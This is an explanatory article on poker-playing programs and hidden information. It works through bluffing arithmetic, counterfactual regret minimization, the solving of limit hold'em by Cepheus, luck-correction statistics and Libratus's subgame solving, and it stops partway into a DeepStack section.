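# What poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy AIs show about acting on hidden information

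## Hidden information, bluffing and what a match can prove

A game has hidden information, or imperfect information, when one player knows something relevant that another does not. Poker is the usual example, since players cannot see each other's cards. In January 2017 a computer program beat top human specialists at two-player no-limit poker for the first time, and in 2019 another program beat professionals at the six-player game. Other programs have reached a high human standard at StarCraft II, a video game in which each player commands an army and sees only the parts of the map near their own units, and at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then all move at once. Programs had already passed the best humans at chess, checkers and Go, but in those games both sides see the whole board. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on another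 poker program, quotes John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, on why he cared about games with hidden information: "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

### Hidden information and chance

Hidden information is different from chance, and a game can have either without the other. *The Games AIs Play*, Robbins's review of game-playing programs, sorts games by both. Chess has neither. Backgammon has dice, but both players see every piece and every roll. Stratego, a board game, has no dice, but players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other. Poker has both a shuffled deck and concealed cards.

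Hidden information is harder to handle than chance alone. A backgammon player can average over the possible rolls and pick the move with the best average. In poker, the averages also depend on which cards the opponent is likely to hold. A bet makes some hands likelier than others, but how much likelier depends on how the opponent plays, and a sensible opponent allows for what their own bets give away. Moravčík and colleagues call this recursive reasoning, and it is why a poker program cannot study one position in isolation the way a chess program can.

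An information set is all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what they have seen. Suppose two players are each dealt one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen. The player with the king knows that the opponent has the ace or the queen. Those two deals form one information set, so the player has to choose a single plan for both.

Suppose Ann and Ben each put down a penny, showing heads or tails. If the pennies match, Ben pays Ann a dollar; if they differ, Ann pays Ben a dollar. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses. If Ann always shows heads, Ben will notice, show tails and win every round. She can protect herself by choosing heads or tails at random, each half the time. This is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* shows that in such a game the half-and-half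 player averages zero whatever the other player does. When both play half and half, neither gains by changing their own strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose Ben shows heads six times in ten. Ann's best response, the strategy that wins the most against a given opponent strategy, is to show heads every time. Over a hundred rounds she wins about 60 dollars and loses about 40, an average profit of 20 cents a round. Ben's exploitability is the amount a best response wins against him minus the amount it would win against an equilibrium strategy. It would win nothing against an equilibrium strategy, so his exploitability is 20 cents a round.

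In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy limits a player's losses whatever the opponent does, but it can win less than a strategy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. If Ben always shows heads, Ann's half-and-half mixture still earns nothing on average, while her best response would earn a dollar a round.

### A bluff worked out

Chris Ferguson, a poker professional, and Tom Ferguson, a mathematician at UCLA, analyse a simple model of a bluff. They call it Basic Endgame because it resembles the last round of betting between two remaining players. In a version with round numbers, the pot holds 100 chips, 50 from each player. One player, the bettor, has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless hand the other half. Both players know those odds, but only the bettor knows which hand it is. The bettor can check or bet 100. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After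 a bet, the other player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot or call by putting in 100 as well.

With the unbeatable hand, the bettor should always bet, since a bet can only add to the winnings. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, uses the indifference principle to work out how often the bettor should bet with the worthless hand and how often the opponent should call. Under this principle, each player mixes actions so that the other does equally well with either choice.

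A caller risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet, and breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff, because (1/3 × 200) − (2/3 × 100) = 0. That is one bluff for every two bets with an unbeatable hand. The bettor bets every unbeatable hand, and worthless hands are just as common, so the bettor reaches this ratio by bluffing with half of the worthless hands. A bluff risks 100 chips to win the 100 in the pot, so it breaks even when the caller calls half the time.

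Counting from the moment the 100 chips are in the pot, an unbeatable hand earns the bettor 100 when the caller folds and 200 when the caller calls, an average of 150. A worthless hand earns zero on average, whether the bettor bluffs or gives up. The two hands are equally likely, so the bettor averages 75. (Ferguson and Ferguson subtract the 50 chips the bettor already put in the pot, so their formula gives 25.) A bettor who never bluffs averages only 50, because the caller can fold to every bet, leaving the bettor with 100 half the time and nothing otherwise.

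The same arithmetic gives the bettor's earnings for other rates of bluffing, against a caller who has found the best response:

| Worthless hands the bettor bluffs with | Caller's best response | Bettor's average, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fold to every bet | 50 |
| One quarter | Fold to every bet | 62.5 |
| Half | Calling and folding do equally well | 75 |
| Three quarters | Call every bet | 62.5 |
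| All | Call every bet | 50 |

Never bluffing and always bluffing are equally bad here, each with an exploitability of 25 chips a hand. The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average. Bluffing gains the extra 25 chips entirely on the unbeatable hands, because an opponent who has to allow for bluffs calls some of the good bets.

Other bet sizes follow the same pattern. In *Game Theory for Humans*, slides for a poker course at MIT, Hawrilenko writes S for the bet as a proportion of the pot. The caller should call with 1/(1 + S) of the hands that beat a bluff, and the bettor should make S/(1 + S) bluffs for each good bet. If the bet is half the pot, the bettor should bluff once for every three good bets, and the caller should call with two thirds of the hands that beat a bluff. How often the bettor should bluff with a worthless hand also depends on how often they have a good one. In *Optimal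 Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971), Friedman shows that a player who appears to have the winning hand a quarter of the time, and who may bet the size of the pot, should bluff with only one worthless hand in six.

The calculation uses only the size of the pot, the size of the bet and the frequency of good hands, so it doesn't require reading a face. The bettor could even announce the plan in advance, because a caller who knows it still concedes 75 chips on average, whether by always calling or always folding. The bettor has to hide only the hand and the outcome of the particular coin toss. The mathematics magazine Plus calls bluffing "a mathematically essential part of the game", and a program can do it without any concept of nerve.

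The model also shows how a program that plays for equilibrium can win, even though the coin game suggested it would only break even. Some mistakes lose money even against an opponent who never adapts. For example, a bettor who checks the unbeatable hand collects 100 chips where betting would have averaged 150. Real poker offers many more chances to make such mistakes than the coin game does.

An equilibrium is hard to calculate in a real poker game. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that the chance of a good hand depends on everything that happened in the earlier rounds, and that it would be "truly remarkable" if both players arrived at the same figure. The caller's own hidden card also changes the estimate. In full-size games, programs usually approach an equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that repeatedly shifts towards actions that would have done better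 than its past choices.

### Telling skill from luck

Most of the poker research concerns Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards then appear face up in stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. Before the deal, two players put in forced bets called the small blind and the big blind, which is twice as large. "Heads-up" means two players, and "no-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to everything in front of them. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, written mbb/hand. A heads-up player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, the average of 1,000 in the big blind and 500 in the small blind. Moravčík and colleagues note that professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable margin.

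Ideally, researchers would judge a program by its exploitability. Nobody can compute that exactly for heads-up no-limit hold'em, because the game has more than 10^160 decision points. Researchers therefore test programs in matches, where the better player may get worse cards.

The tool for separating skill from luck is the standard error, which describes how far an average is likely to stray from its true value by chance:

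standard error = (spread of results per hand) ÷ √(number of hands)

The spread is the standard deviation of a single hand's result. The variances of independent hands add, so the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of hands. The square root appears because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Researchers reset both players' chips after every hand, which helps make the hands independent. As a rule of thumb, if the players were equal, an average more than two standard errors from zero would occur by luck only about one time in twenty.

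Poker results vary a lot from hand to hand. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands between two copies of a program and found a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand, or 13,000 mbb. Over 10,000 hands that leaves a standard error of 130 mbb/hand, far more than a professional's sizable margin. It takes about 270,000 hands for a true edge of 50 mbb/hand to be two standard errors above zero. In a 2015 match, an earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb/hand, which poker players consider a huge defeat. Even after 80,000 hands, Burch and colleagues judged the result to be only on the edge of statistical significance. If the standard deviation was similar to that in their simulations, the standard error was about 46 mbb/hand, so the loss was almost exactly two standard errors.

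Long matches take up a lot of the human players' time. When the program Libratus beat four heads-up specialists in 2017, the test kept them busy from morning to evening for 20 days, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*.

Burch and colleagues devised AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) to evaluate poker programs with fewer hands. The evaluators know the probability of every card and, because they have the program's strategy, the probability of every random choice it made. After each such event, they compare the estimated value of the new position with the average over everything that could have happened, and subtract the difference from the result as luck. They also replace the program's actual cards with an average over all the cards it might have held, weighted by likelihood. These corrections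 average zero whatever value estimates are used, so the method favours neither side, and poor estimates only remove less noise. In the simulated hands, the spread fell from 13 big blinds to about 4. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the spread, so about a tenth as many are enough.

In the DeepStack matches, the AIVAT correction barely changed the program's winnings over 44,852 hands, from 492 mbb/hand to 486, but it moved the result from just over 4 standard errors above zero to more than 20. For Pluribus, which played six-player poker against professionals, the correction turned a loss into an estimated win. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus lost 70 mbb/hand in actual chips, with a standard error of 88. Its developers' AIVAT estimate was a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. The raw result is compatible with a good player or a bad one, while the adjusted result passes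 the usual one-sided test, though not by a wide margin.

The adjustment for luck depends on value estimates, and Kim and Sandholm show that anyone who tunes those estimates after seeing the hands can prove whatever they like. Using the Pluribus hands and a simpler form of the method, which corrects only for the cards dealt, they produced estimates under which all fourteen participants won more than 2,000 mbb/hand. That is impossible, because one player's gain is another's loss. With other estimates, they could "show" with overwhelming statistical significance that each participant had won, and also that each had lost. They recommend fixing the value estimates before looking at the data. They also say that the Pluribus results were correct and that they know of no published study that broke this rule. Still, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation from the public hands, because the full correction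 needs Pluribus's own action probabilities. Without them, Kim and Sandholm's best estimate was a loss of 22 mbb/hand with a standard error of 75, which is too uncertain to show whether Pluribus won or lost.

### What "superhuman" should mean

A program is superhuman at a game if it beats the best human players, under conditions its developers state, over enough games to make luck an implausible explanation. Such a claim depends heavily on who the opponents are. DeepStack played 33 people from 17 countries who had described themselves as professionals when they registered, and only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands requested, so Moravčík and colleagues wrote "expert-level" in their title. Brown and Sandholm used the stronger word "superhuman" for Libratus in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, because its four opponents were top specialists in that form of the game.

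Conditions such as the stakes, the time allowed and whether the humans could study the program between sessions also matter. A program that is superhuman by this definition may still be exploitable, because a match measures only how it did against the people who played. The score would not reflect a best response that none of them found.

Two claims about these matches deserve testing. The first is that they show machines can beat humans under uncertainty. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, the developers of Libratus called its victory statistically significant and not simply a matter of luck. If they are right, the claim is true at least of poker. Its supporters usually make a second claim, that the methods apply more widely. Moravčík and colleagues expected methods like theirs to help wherever one side knows something another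 does not, such as in defending strategic resources or making decisions about medical treatment.

The other claim is that closed games are poor proxies for real conflict. In a closed game, the rules fix the players, legal actions, payoffs and end in advance, and someone enforces them. A poker player does not know which position they are in, but does know the possible positions and the odds of the deal. *Game Theory* lists as the first standard assumption of the field that all the players know the structure of the game and know that the others know it. Ferguson and Ferguson concede that even poker does not always meet these conditions. A player may unknowingly leak information through hesitation or nervousness, and their model covers neither this nor cheating. They mention a California casino where someone gathered information about the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed it to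 a player at the table.

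## From the theory of bluffing to a solved poker game, 1928–2015

### Von Neumann's theorem and the first poker models

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers every finite two-player zero-sum game, including those with hidden information. Each such game has a value, v. One player has a mixed strategy that wins at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that limits the average loss to v. In the pennies game v is zero.

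Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger (2024), in *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, write the theorem as a pair of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let m(i, j) be the first player's payoff when plan i meets plan j. The first player chooses probabilities x(i) and the second chooses probabilities y(j):

maximise v₁ so that Σᵢ x(i) m(i, j) ≥ v₁ for every j

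minimise v₂ so that Σⱼ y(j) m(i, j) ≤ v₂ for every i

By the theorem, the largest possible v₁ equals the smallest possible v₂, and that number is the value of the game.

Von Neumann returned to poker in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In their model, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. The first player can bet a fixed amount or check, which leads straight to a comparison of hands. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, solve it with the indifference principle. Suppose the bet is 2 chips, the size of the pot. The first player bets with hands below a (bluffs) and above b (good hands), and the second player calls with hands above c. Three conditions fix these numbers:

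- With hand c, the second player breaks even on a call, which wins 4 chips against a bluff and loses 2 against a good hand. So 4a = 2(1 − b).
- With hand a, the first player does equally well by betting or checking. A bet wins 2 chips if the opponent folds and loses 2 otherwise, while a check wins the 2 chips in the pot against any lower hand. So 2c − 2(1 − c) = 2a.
- With hand b, the first player gains from a bet only if worse hands call at least as often as better ones. So b lies halfway between c and 1.

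The solution is a = 1/9, b = 7/9 and c = 5/9. One bet in three is a bluff, as in the coin-toss model of the previous section, and the first player wins a ninth of a chip per hand on average. The first player bluffs with the worst hands, because a middling hand can still win after a check. The French mathematician Émile Borel had published a similar model in 1938, in which a player who does not bet forfeits the pot. With that one change, the first player does better to bluff with the best of the weak hands.

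In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in one chip and draws a card, and the players take turns to pass or bet one chip. Two passes or two bets in a row lead to a comparison of cards, and a player who passes after a bet loses the chip already in the pot. The second player's only optimal strategy after a pass is to bet always with a 3 and a third of the time with a 1. After a bet, it is to call always with a 3 and a third of the time with a 2. The first player has many optimal strategies, most of which mix bluffing with a 1 and holding back with a 3, but still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Kuhn thought the amount of computation was the only obstacle to analyzing real poker in the same way. Even in his game, the right amount of bluffing depends on the stakes, and neither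 player bluffs when the bet is twice the opening chip.

### Why chess methods did not carry over

A chess program can work backwards from finished games, or search a few moves ahead and estimate the result. These methods don't work in poker because each player's best decision depends on the other's. In Kuhn's game, a player who holds the 2 and faces a bet has to know how often the opponent bets with a 1. But how often the opponent should bluff depends on how often the player calls with a 2, so neither decision can be settled first.

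Bowling, Burch and colleagues compare poker with checkers in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has fewer possible states than checkers. Yet the poker program Polaris won its first meaningful match against professionals 17 years after the checkers program Chinook first won a game against the world champion.

The linear programs above can solve poker games, but they need a row or column for every complete plan. Kuhn's game has 27 plans for one player and 64 for the other. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has more than 10^86. In the 1990s Daphne Koller and her colleagues developed a more compact method that assigns probabilities to sequences of a player's own actions instead of complete plans. Its memory use still grew with the square of the number of information sets, and in 1997 Koller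 and Avi Pfeffer wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". By 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm had used the method to solve a simplified hold'em game with about 4 million information sets.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays both sides of a game many times and adjusts both strategies after each iteration. Regret measures how much more a player would have won by always choosing one particular action. CFR stores a regret for each action at each information set, so the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the number of information sets and is far less than it would need to store a regret for each complete plan.

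**Counterfactual value.** Take an information set I. The player cannot tell which position h in I is the real one, so the algorithm gives each position a weight w(h), the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead there. The player's own earlier choices do not count, as if the player had been trying to reach I. If u(h) is the player's average winnings from h when both sides continue with their current strategies, then

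v(I) = Σ w(h) u(h) ÷ W(I), where W(I) = Σ w(h)

The notation v(I, a) means the same value when the player takes action a at I. In Kuhn's game, a player might hold the 2 and face a bet from an opponent who bets with every 3 and half of the 1s. The opponent is twice as likely to hold the 3 as the 1. Calling wins 2 chips against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, so it loses 2/3 of a chip on average. Folding loses 1 chip, so calling is better.

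**Regret.** After each iteration t, the algorithm adds the difference between each action's value and the value of the current strategy:

R(I, a) = Σₜ Wₜ(I) × [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)]

(Zinkevich and colleagues divide this by the number of iterations, which makes no difference to the next step.)

**Regret matching.** The next strategy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

p(a) = R⁺(I, a) ÷ Σ_b R⁺(I, b)

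Here R⁺ is the regret, with zero in place of any negative number. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.

Suppose the cumulative regrets are 0 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising. They total 4, so the next strategy folds with probability 0, calls with probability 1/4 and raises with probability 3/4. Suppose that in the next iteration folding is worth 0 chips, calling 2 and raising −2, and take W(I) as 1 for simplicity. The current strategy earns (1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 2) = −1. This iteration's regrets are 1 for folding, 3 for calling and −1 for raising, which bring the cumulative regrets to 1, 4 and 2. The next strategy folds with probability 1/7, calls with probability 4/7 and raises with probability 2/7.

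**Averaging.** The current strategies may never settle. In the pennies game they can keep swinging between heads and tails as each player responds to the other. CFR's answer is the average of all the strategies so far, with each iteration weighted by q, the probability that the player's own choices lead to I:

average p(a) = Σₜ qₜ(I) pₜ(a) ÷ Σₜ qₜ(I)

If no fixed strategy would have improved either player's winnings by as much as ε per hand, the two average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. This is because the best fixed strategy against everything the opponent has played is also a best response to the opponent's average strategy, so that response wins less than ε more per hand than the player actually won. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the actual winnings cancel when the two players' totals are added, and the two best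 responses together win less than 2ε.

Zinkevich and colleagues also prove that regret falls. A player's average regret is at most

Δ × N × √A ÷ √T

where Δ is the range of payoffs, N the number of the player's information sets, A the largest number of actions at any of them and T the number of iterations. Four times as many iterations halve this limit. In their poker experiments the number of iterations needed grew only in proportion to the number of information sets, much more slowly than the formula allows for.

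The guarantee requires two players, payoffs that sum to zero and perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own actions or what they knew when they acted. If payoffs do not sum to zero, the players' actual winnings do not cancel. With three players, separate averages for the two opponents do not record how their strategies changed together, so the best strategy against their past play may not be a best response to the averages. A program can still run CFR in such games, but low regret no longer shows that it has found an equilibrium.

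### Abstraction and its cost

Heads-up limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, too many for CFR in 2007. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore used an abstraction, a smaller version of the game in which similar hands count as the same. They ranked hands by the average square of their eventual chance of winning. Squaring favours hands that end up clearly good or clearly bad. A hand certain to finish with an even chance scores 0.25, while one equally likely to become a sure winner or a sure loser scores 0.5. They sorted the hands into ten groups in each betting round, which left 57 million information sets.

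Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. A best response that used the same groups of hands could win only 2.2 mbb/hand against the resulting strategy. But a real opponent can tell apart hands that the program treats as identical, and Zinkevich and colleagues warned that their figure did not apply to such an opponent.

In 2011 researchers found a fast way to calculate a best response in the full game. The extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017) lists the results for programs from the University of Alberta, next to their losses against Cepheus, a later program that plays very close to equilibrium:

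| Program | Loss to a best response, mbb/hand | Loss to Cepheus, mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008 with a strategy that a perfect opponent could have beaten for 235 mbb/hand. Hyperborean 2009 used a finer abstraction, which its developers solved in separate pieces. It was far more exploitable than the earlier programs but did better against Cepheus, so matches between programs would have ranked it as an improvement.

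Coarse groups were only part of the problem. CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 but searched within it for the strategy that was least exploitable in the full game. Its exploitability was about two thirds lower, but its result against Cepheus was not clearly different.

### Cepheus

In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that heads-up limit hold'em was "essentially weakly solved". Their program, Cepheus, used no abstraction. They merged only strategically identical hands, such as those that become the same when the suits are relabelled, which left 1.38 × 10^13 information sets. Storing the regrets and the strategy uncompressed would have taken 262 terabytes. Compression reduced this to under 17 terabytes, and later dropping the average strategy reduced it to 10.9.

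Bowling and colleagues used a variant of the algorithm called CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin, one of the team, had developed. Most versions of CFR update a sample of the game in each iteration, whereas CFR+ updates all of it. CFR+ also resets negative regrets to zero. In ordinary CFR, an action with a regret of −100 needs a long run of good results before the program tries it again, but in CFR+ one good result is enough. The current strategy was also less exploitable than the average strategy, so they used it as their solution. No theorem guaranteed this, and they checked the strategy by calculating the best response to it directly.

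The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, a total of 900 core-years. After 1,579 iterations, the remaining exploitability was 0.986 mbb/hand.

A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that secures at least the game's value from the starting position. Cepheus falls slightly short of that, so Bowling and colleagues asked whether anyone could notice the difference. They imagined a person who plays the best response to Cepheus without a mistake for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, which makes about 61 million hands. The standard deviation in limit hold'em is about 5 big blinds per hand, so the standard error over that many hands is 0.64 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player with a true edge of 1.64 standard errors, or 1.05 mbb/hand, would still finish behind one time in 20. Bowling and colleagues rounded this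 down to a threshold of 1 mbb/hand, and Cepheus's expected loss to a best response is a little over 1% below it.

The word "essentially" therefore refers to a statistical convention, and a different confidence level or a longer lifetime would change the threshold. The bound on exploitability holds regardless of that choice, against any opponent in this game, including one who has read the whole strategy.

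The solution also settled some old arguments among players. The dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand. As the dealer, Cepheus almost never opens by calling, and it almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, even with a pair of aces.

Visitors to a public website later played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus and lost about 170 mbb/hand on average. Bowling and colleagues note that many of these players were weak or gave up early. The researchers also ranked the players with at least 500 hands on half of each player's hands and measured their results on the other half, where the top fifth still lost 87 mbb/hand.

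### No-limit poker in 2015

The same method could not solve no-limit hold'em, because CFR needs storage for every information set and the game has more of them than any computer could hold. Programs therefore had to group bet sizes as well as cards.

Carnegie Mellon's entry was Claudico, a successor to Tartanian7, which had won the latest Annual Computer Poker Competition. More than a million core-hours of computation went into Claudico. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), Claudico and its predecessor had beaten all the best programs, but Claudico had never faced elite professionals. Its four opponents were Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Walters and Watts (2015), in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*, wrote that the four were confident they would crush it.

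The professionals finished $732,713 ahead in play money, the 91 mbb/hand margin described in the previous section. According to The Robot Report, Li won $529,033, Polk won $213,671, Kim won $70,491 and Les lost $80,482 over 20,000 hands each, with a big blind of $100.

Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, called the match a statistical tie. That is too generous to the program, because a margin on the edge of significance is weak evidence that the sides were equal. Later that year, in *Claudico*, Brown and Sandholm (2015) described the program as the first to compete with the very best humans at no-limit hold'em.

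The second half of the match was closer. The professionals led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands (Crowe, 2015, *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*), or about 149 mbb/hand, compared with 28 over the remaining hands. With a standard error of more than 60 mbb/hand in each half, the change could easily have been luck. Brown and Sandholm brought Libratus to the same casino in January 2017.

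## Two-player no-limit poker: DeepStack and Libratus, 2016–2017

Two programs beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, finished its matches in December 2016, and Carnegie Mellon's Libratus finished in January 2017. Earlier programs such as Claudico worked out most of their strategy in advance, for a simplified version of the game. DeepStack and Libratus calculated much of theirs during the hand, for the exact situation on the table. Chess programs had long calculated during play, but hidden information makes this much harder in poker.

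### Why part of a hand cannot be solved alone

In poker research, a subgame is everything that can still happen after a given sequence of public cards and bets. Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a coin toss in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* to explain why a program cannot solve a subgame without considering the rest of the game.

Suppose Ann tosses a coin and only she sees how it lands. She can sell the coin or play. Selling earns her 50 cents on average if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. If she plays, Ben guesses how it landed. She pays him a dollar if he is right, and he pays her a dollar if he is wrong.

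Ben's guess resembles the one in the pennies game, but the half-and-half mixture that was best there lets Ann make an average of 25 cents a toss here. She sells every heads for 50 cents and plays every tails, which averages zero. She makes 75 cents a toss if he always guesses heads, and 25 if he always guesses tails.

Ben's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. If Ann plays with heads, she then earns an average of (3/4 × $1) − (1/4 × $1) = $0.50. If she plays with tails, she loses an average of $0.50. Selling would give her the same amounts. Overall she averages zero, and Ben cannot hold her below that because she can always sell.

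If the prices are swapped, so that selling earns Ann 50 cents for tails and costs her 50 cents for heads, Ben should guess heads three quarters of the time. His choices and payoffs after Ann plays are the same as before. Only what Ann could have earned by selling has changed, and she has already turned down that option when Ben guesses.

### Safe subgame solving

A program can start from a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improve it in the subgames it reaches. In Brown and Sandholm's example, Ann's blueprint is to play three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Ben's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit a quarter of the time. Forfeiting pays Ann a dollar however the coin landed and is never a good idea, so Ben's blueprint can be improved.

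The simplest method, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that Ann follows her blueprint. The coin is then heads 60% of the time when she plays, so Ben should always guess heads. But Ann can respond by selling every heads and playing every tails, which makes her 75 cents a toss, compared with at most 50 against Ben's blueprint.

Safe subgame solving adds an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame, so it does not need to assume that Ann follows her blueprint. For each way the coin can land, Ann can enter the subgame or take a fixed payment equal to the most she could earn against Ben's blueprint. The payments are zero for heads and 50 cents for tails. The solver looks for a strategy for Ben that gives Ann no more than the payment for either outcome, because she would enter the subgame whenever it earned her more. Ben can meet these limits if he stops forfeiting and guesses heads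 between half and three quarters of the time.

This protects Ben from doing worse than his blueprint, but it still rules out his best strategy. Brown and Sandholm made two changes:

- The solver allows for mistakes the opponent has already made. Ann gives up a 50-cent sale when she plays a heads, so Ben can let her earn up to 50 cents with it. In poker, a program need not worry much about an opponent who holds a seven and a two of different suits, since that player should have folded at the start.
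- The solver replaces the payments with estimates of what Ann would earn if Ben played the subgame as well as possible. If the estimates are exact, the payments are 50 cents for heads and minus 50 cents for tails, and the only strategy that satisfies both is Ben's best one.

The table shows Ann's average earnings if she plays her best response to each of Ben's strategies. Where several strategies are safe, the table uses the one that keeps Ann's earnings furthest below her payments, measured on the coin where that gap is smaller.

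| Ben's method | How often he guesses heads | Ann's average, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (tails 25%, forfeit 25%) | 50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 75 |
| Safe solving | 62.5% | 37.5 |
| Safe solving that allows for Ann's mistake | 50% | 25 |
| Safe solving with exact estimates | 25% | 0 |

In a real poker game the estimates come from the blueprint and are not exact. If none of them is wrong by more than Δ, the resulting exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than the lowest achievable by changing only the subgames. A poor blueprint can still give good estimates. In a two-round version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm used an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. It produced a strategy for one player that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 mbb/hand, but its estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb/hand, close to the true figure of 37.

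They also measured how the methods affect exploitability. In one two-round game, safe solving reduced it from 41 mbb/hand to 10, while unsafe solving raised it to 397. But unsafe solving often worked well. In a three-round game, it reduced exploitability from 346 mbb/hand to 79, compared with 73 for safe solving.

### How Libratus worked

Libratus had three parts: a blueprint, a subgame solver and a self-improver. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm put the total computation at about 25 million core-hours, or roughly 2,900 years on a single processor core. Experiments and evaluation took about half of that.

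Libratus computed its blueprint strategy by solving a simplified version of the game, with 10^12 decision points instead of 10^161. The simplified version did not group hands in the first two betting rounds, but it sorted 55 million hands into 2.5 million groups in the third round and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth. It also allowed only some bet sizes, most of which the developers took from the common bets of earlier programs. Libratus solved this version with a form of CFR that usually skipped actions with very negative regrets, which made it about three times as fast. Libratus played directly from the blueprint only in the early part of a hand. In later rounds, its subgame solver used estimates from the blueprint.

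**The subgame solver.** When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus solved the rest of it again without grouping any hands. It also solved a new subgame each time the opponent bet, which Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. Earlier programs rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest size in their abstraction. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but the right response to $150 may differ greatly from the response to either $100 or $200. Libratus instead added the actual bet to the subgame. For each hand the opponent might hold, it set the imaginary payment to the most that hand could have earned with a bet size already in the abstraction, so an unusual bet should gain the opponent nothing.

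To test this, Brown and Sandholm took a two-round game with three bet sizes and removed the three-quarter-pot bet from one player's abstraction. When that player rounded the missing bet to another size, an opponent playing a best response could win 1,465 mbb/hand, almost twice what the player would lose by folding every hand. When the player used nested solving instead, the opponent could win 119 mbb/hand.

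Carnegie Mellon University announced that any late changes to the strategy "would only improve" it. This claim is stronger than what the developers proved, because using estimates can make a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, within the 2Δ limit. Brown and Sandholm also note in their report on the match that Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, on first reaching the third round, because it required less advance computation.

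In the first two betting rounds, Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets to the nearest size in its blueprint. Each night, a module called the self-improver chose three bet sizes based on how often opponents had used them in the first round and how far they were from the nearest blueprint size. It calculated a response to each on the supercomputer and added those that were ready by morning.

This differs from studying an opponent's habits in order to exploit them. A program that folds less because one opponent bluffs a lot can lose to an opponent who stops bluffing. For the new bets, Libratus mostly calculated near-equilibrium responses that would work against anyone. As a partial exception, for some bet sizes it calculated responses as if the opponent would use only that size, a riskier approach that Brown and Sandholm say could count as exploitative. It used those responses only against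 players who chose that size most of the time.

Tests against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, suggest that the subgame solver mattered most. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. With some of its least likely actions removed, it won by 18 ± 21. With nested subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28.

### How DeepStack worked

DeepStack used a method that Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving instead of a blueprint. Each time it had to act, it solved the current situation, took one action and discarded the strategy. It kept only two lists between decisions. The first was its own range, the probability that it would hold each hand given how it had played. The second was the amount the opponent could expect to win with each hand, which served as the payments in the next safe solve.

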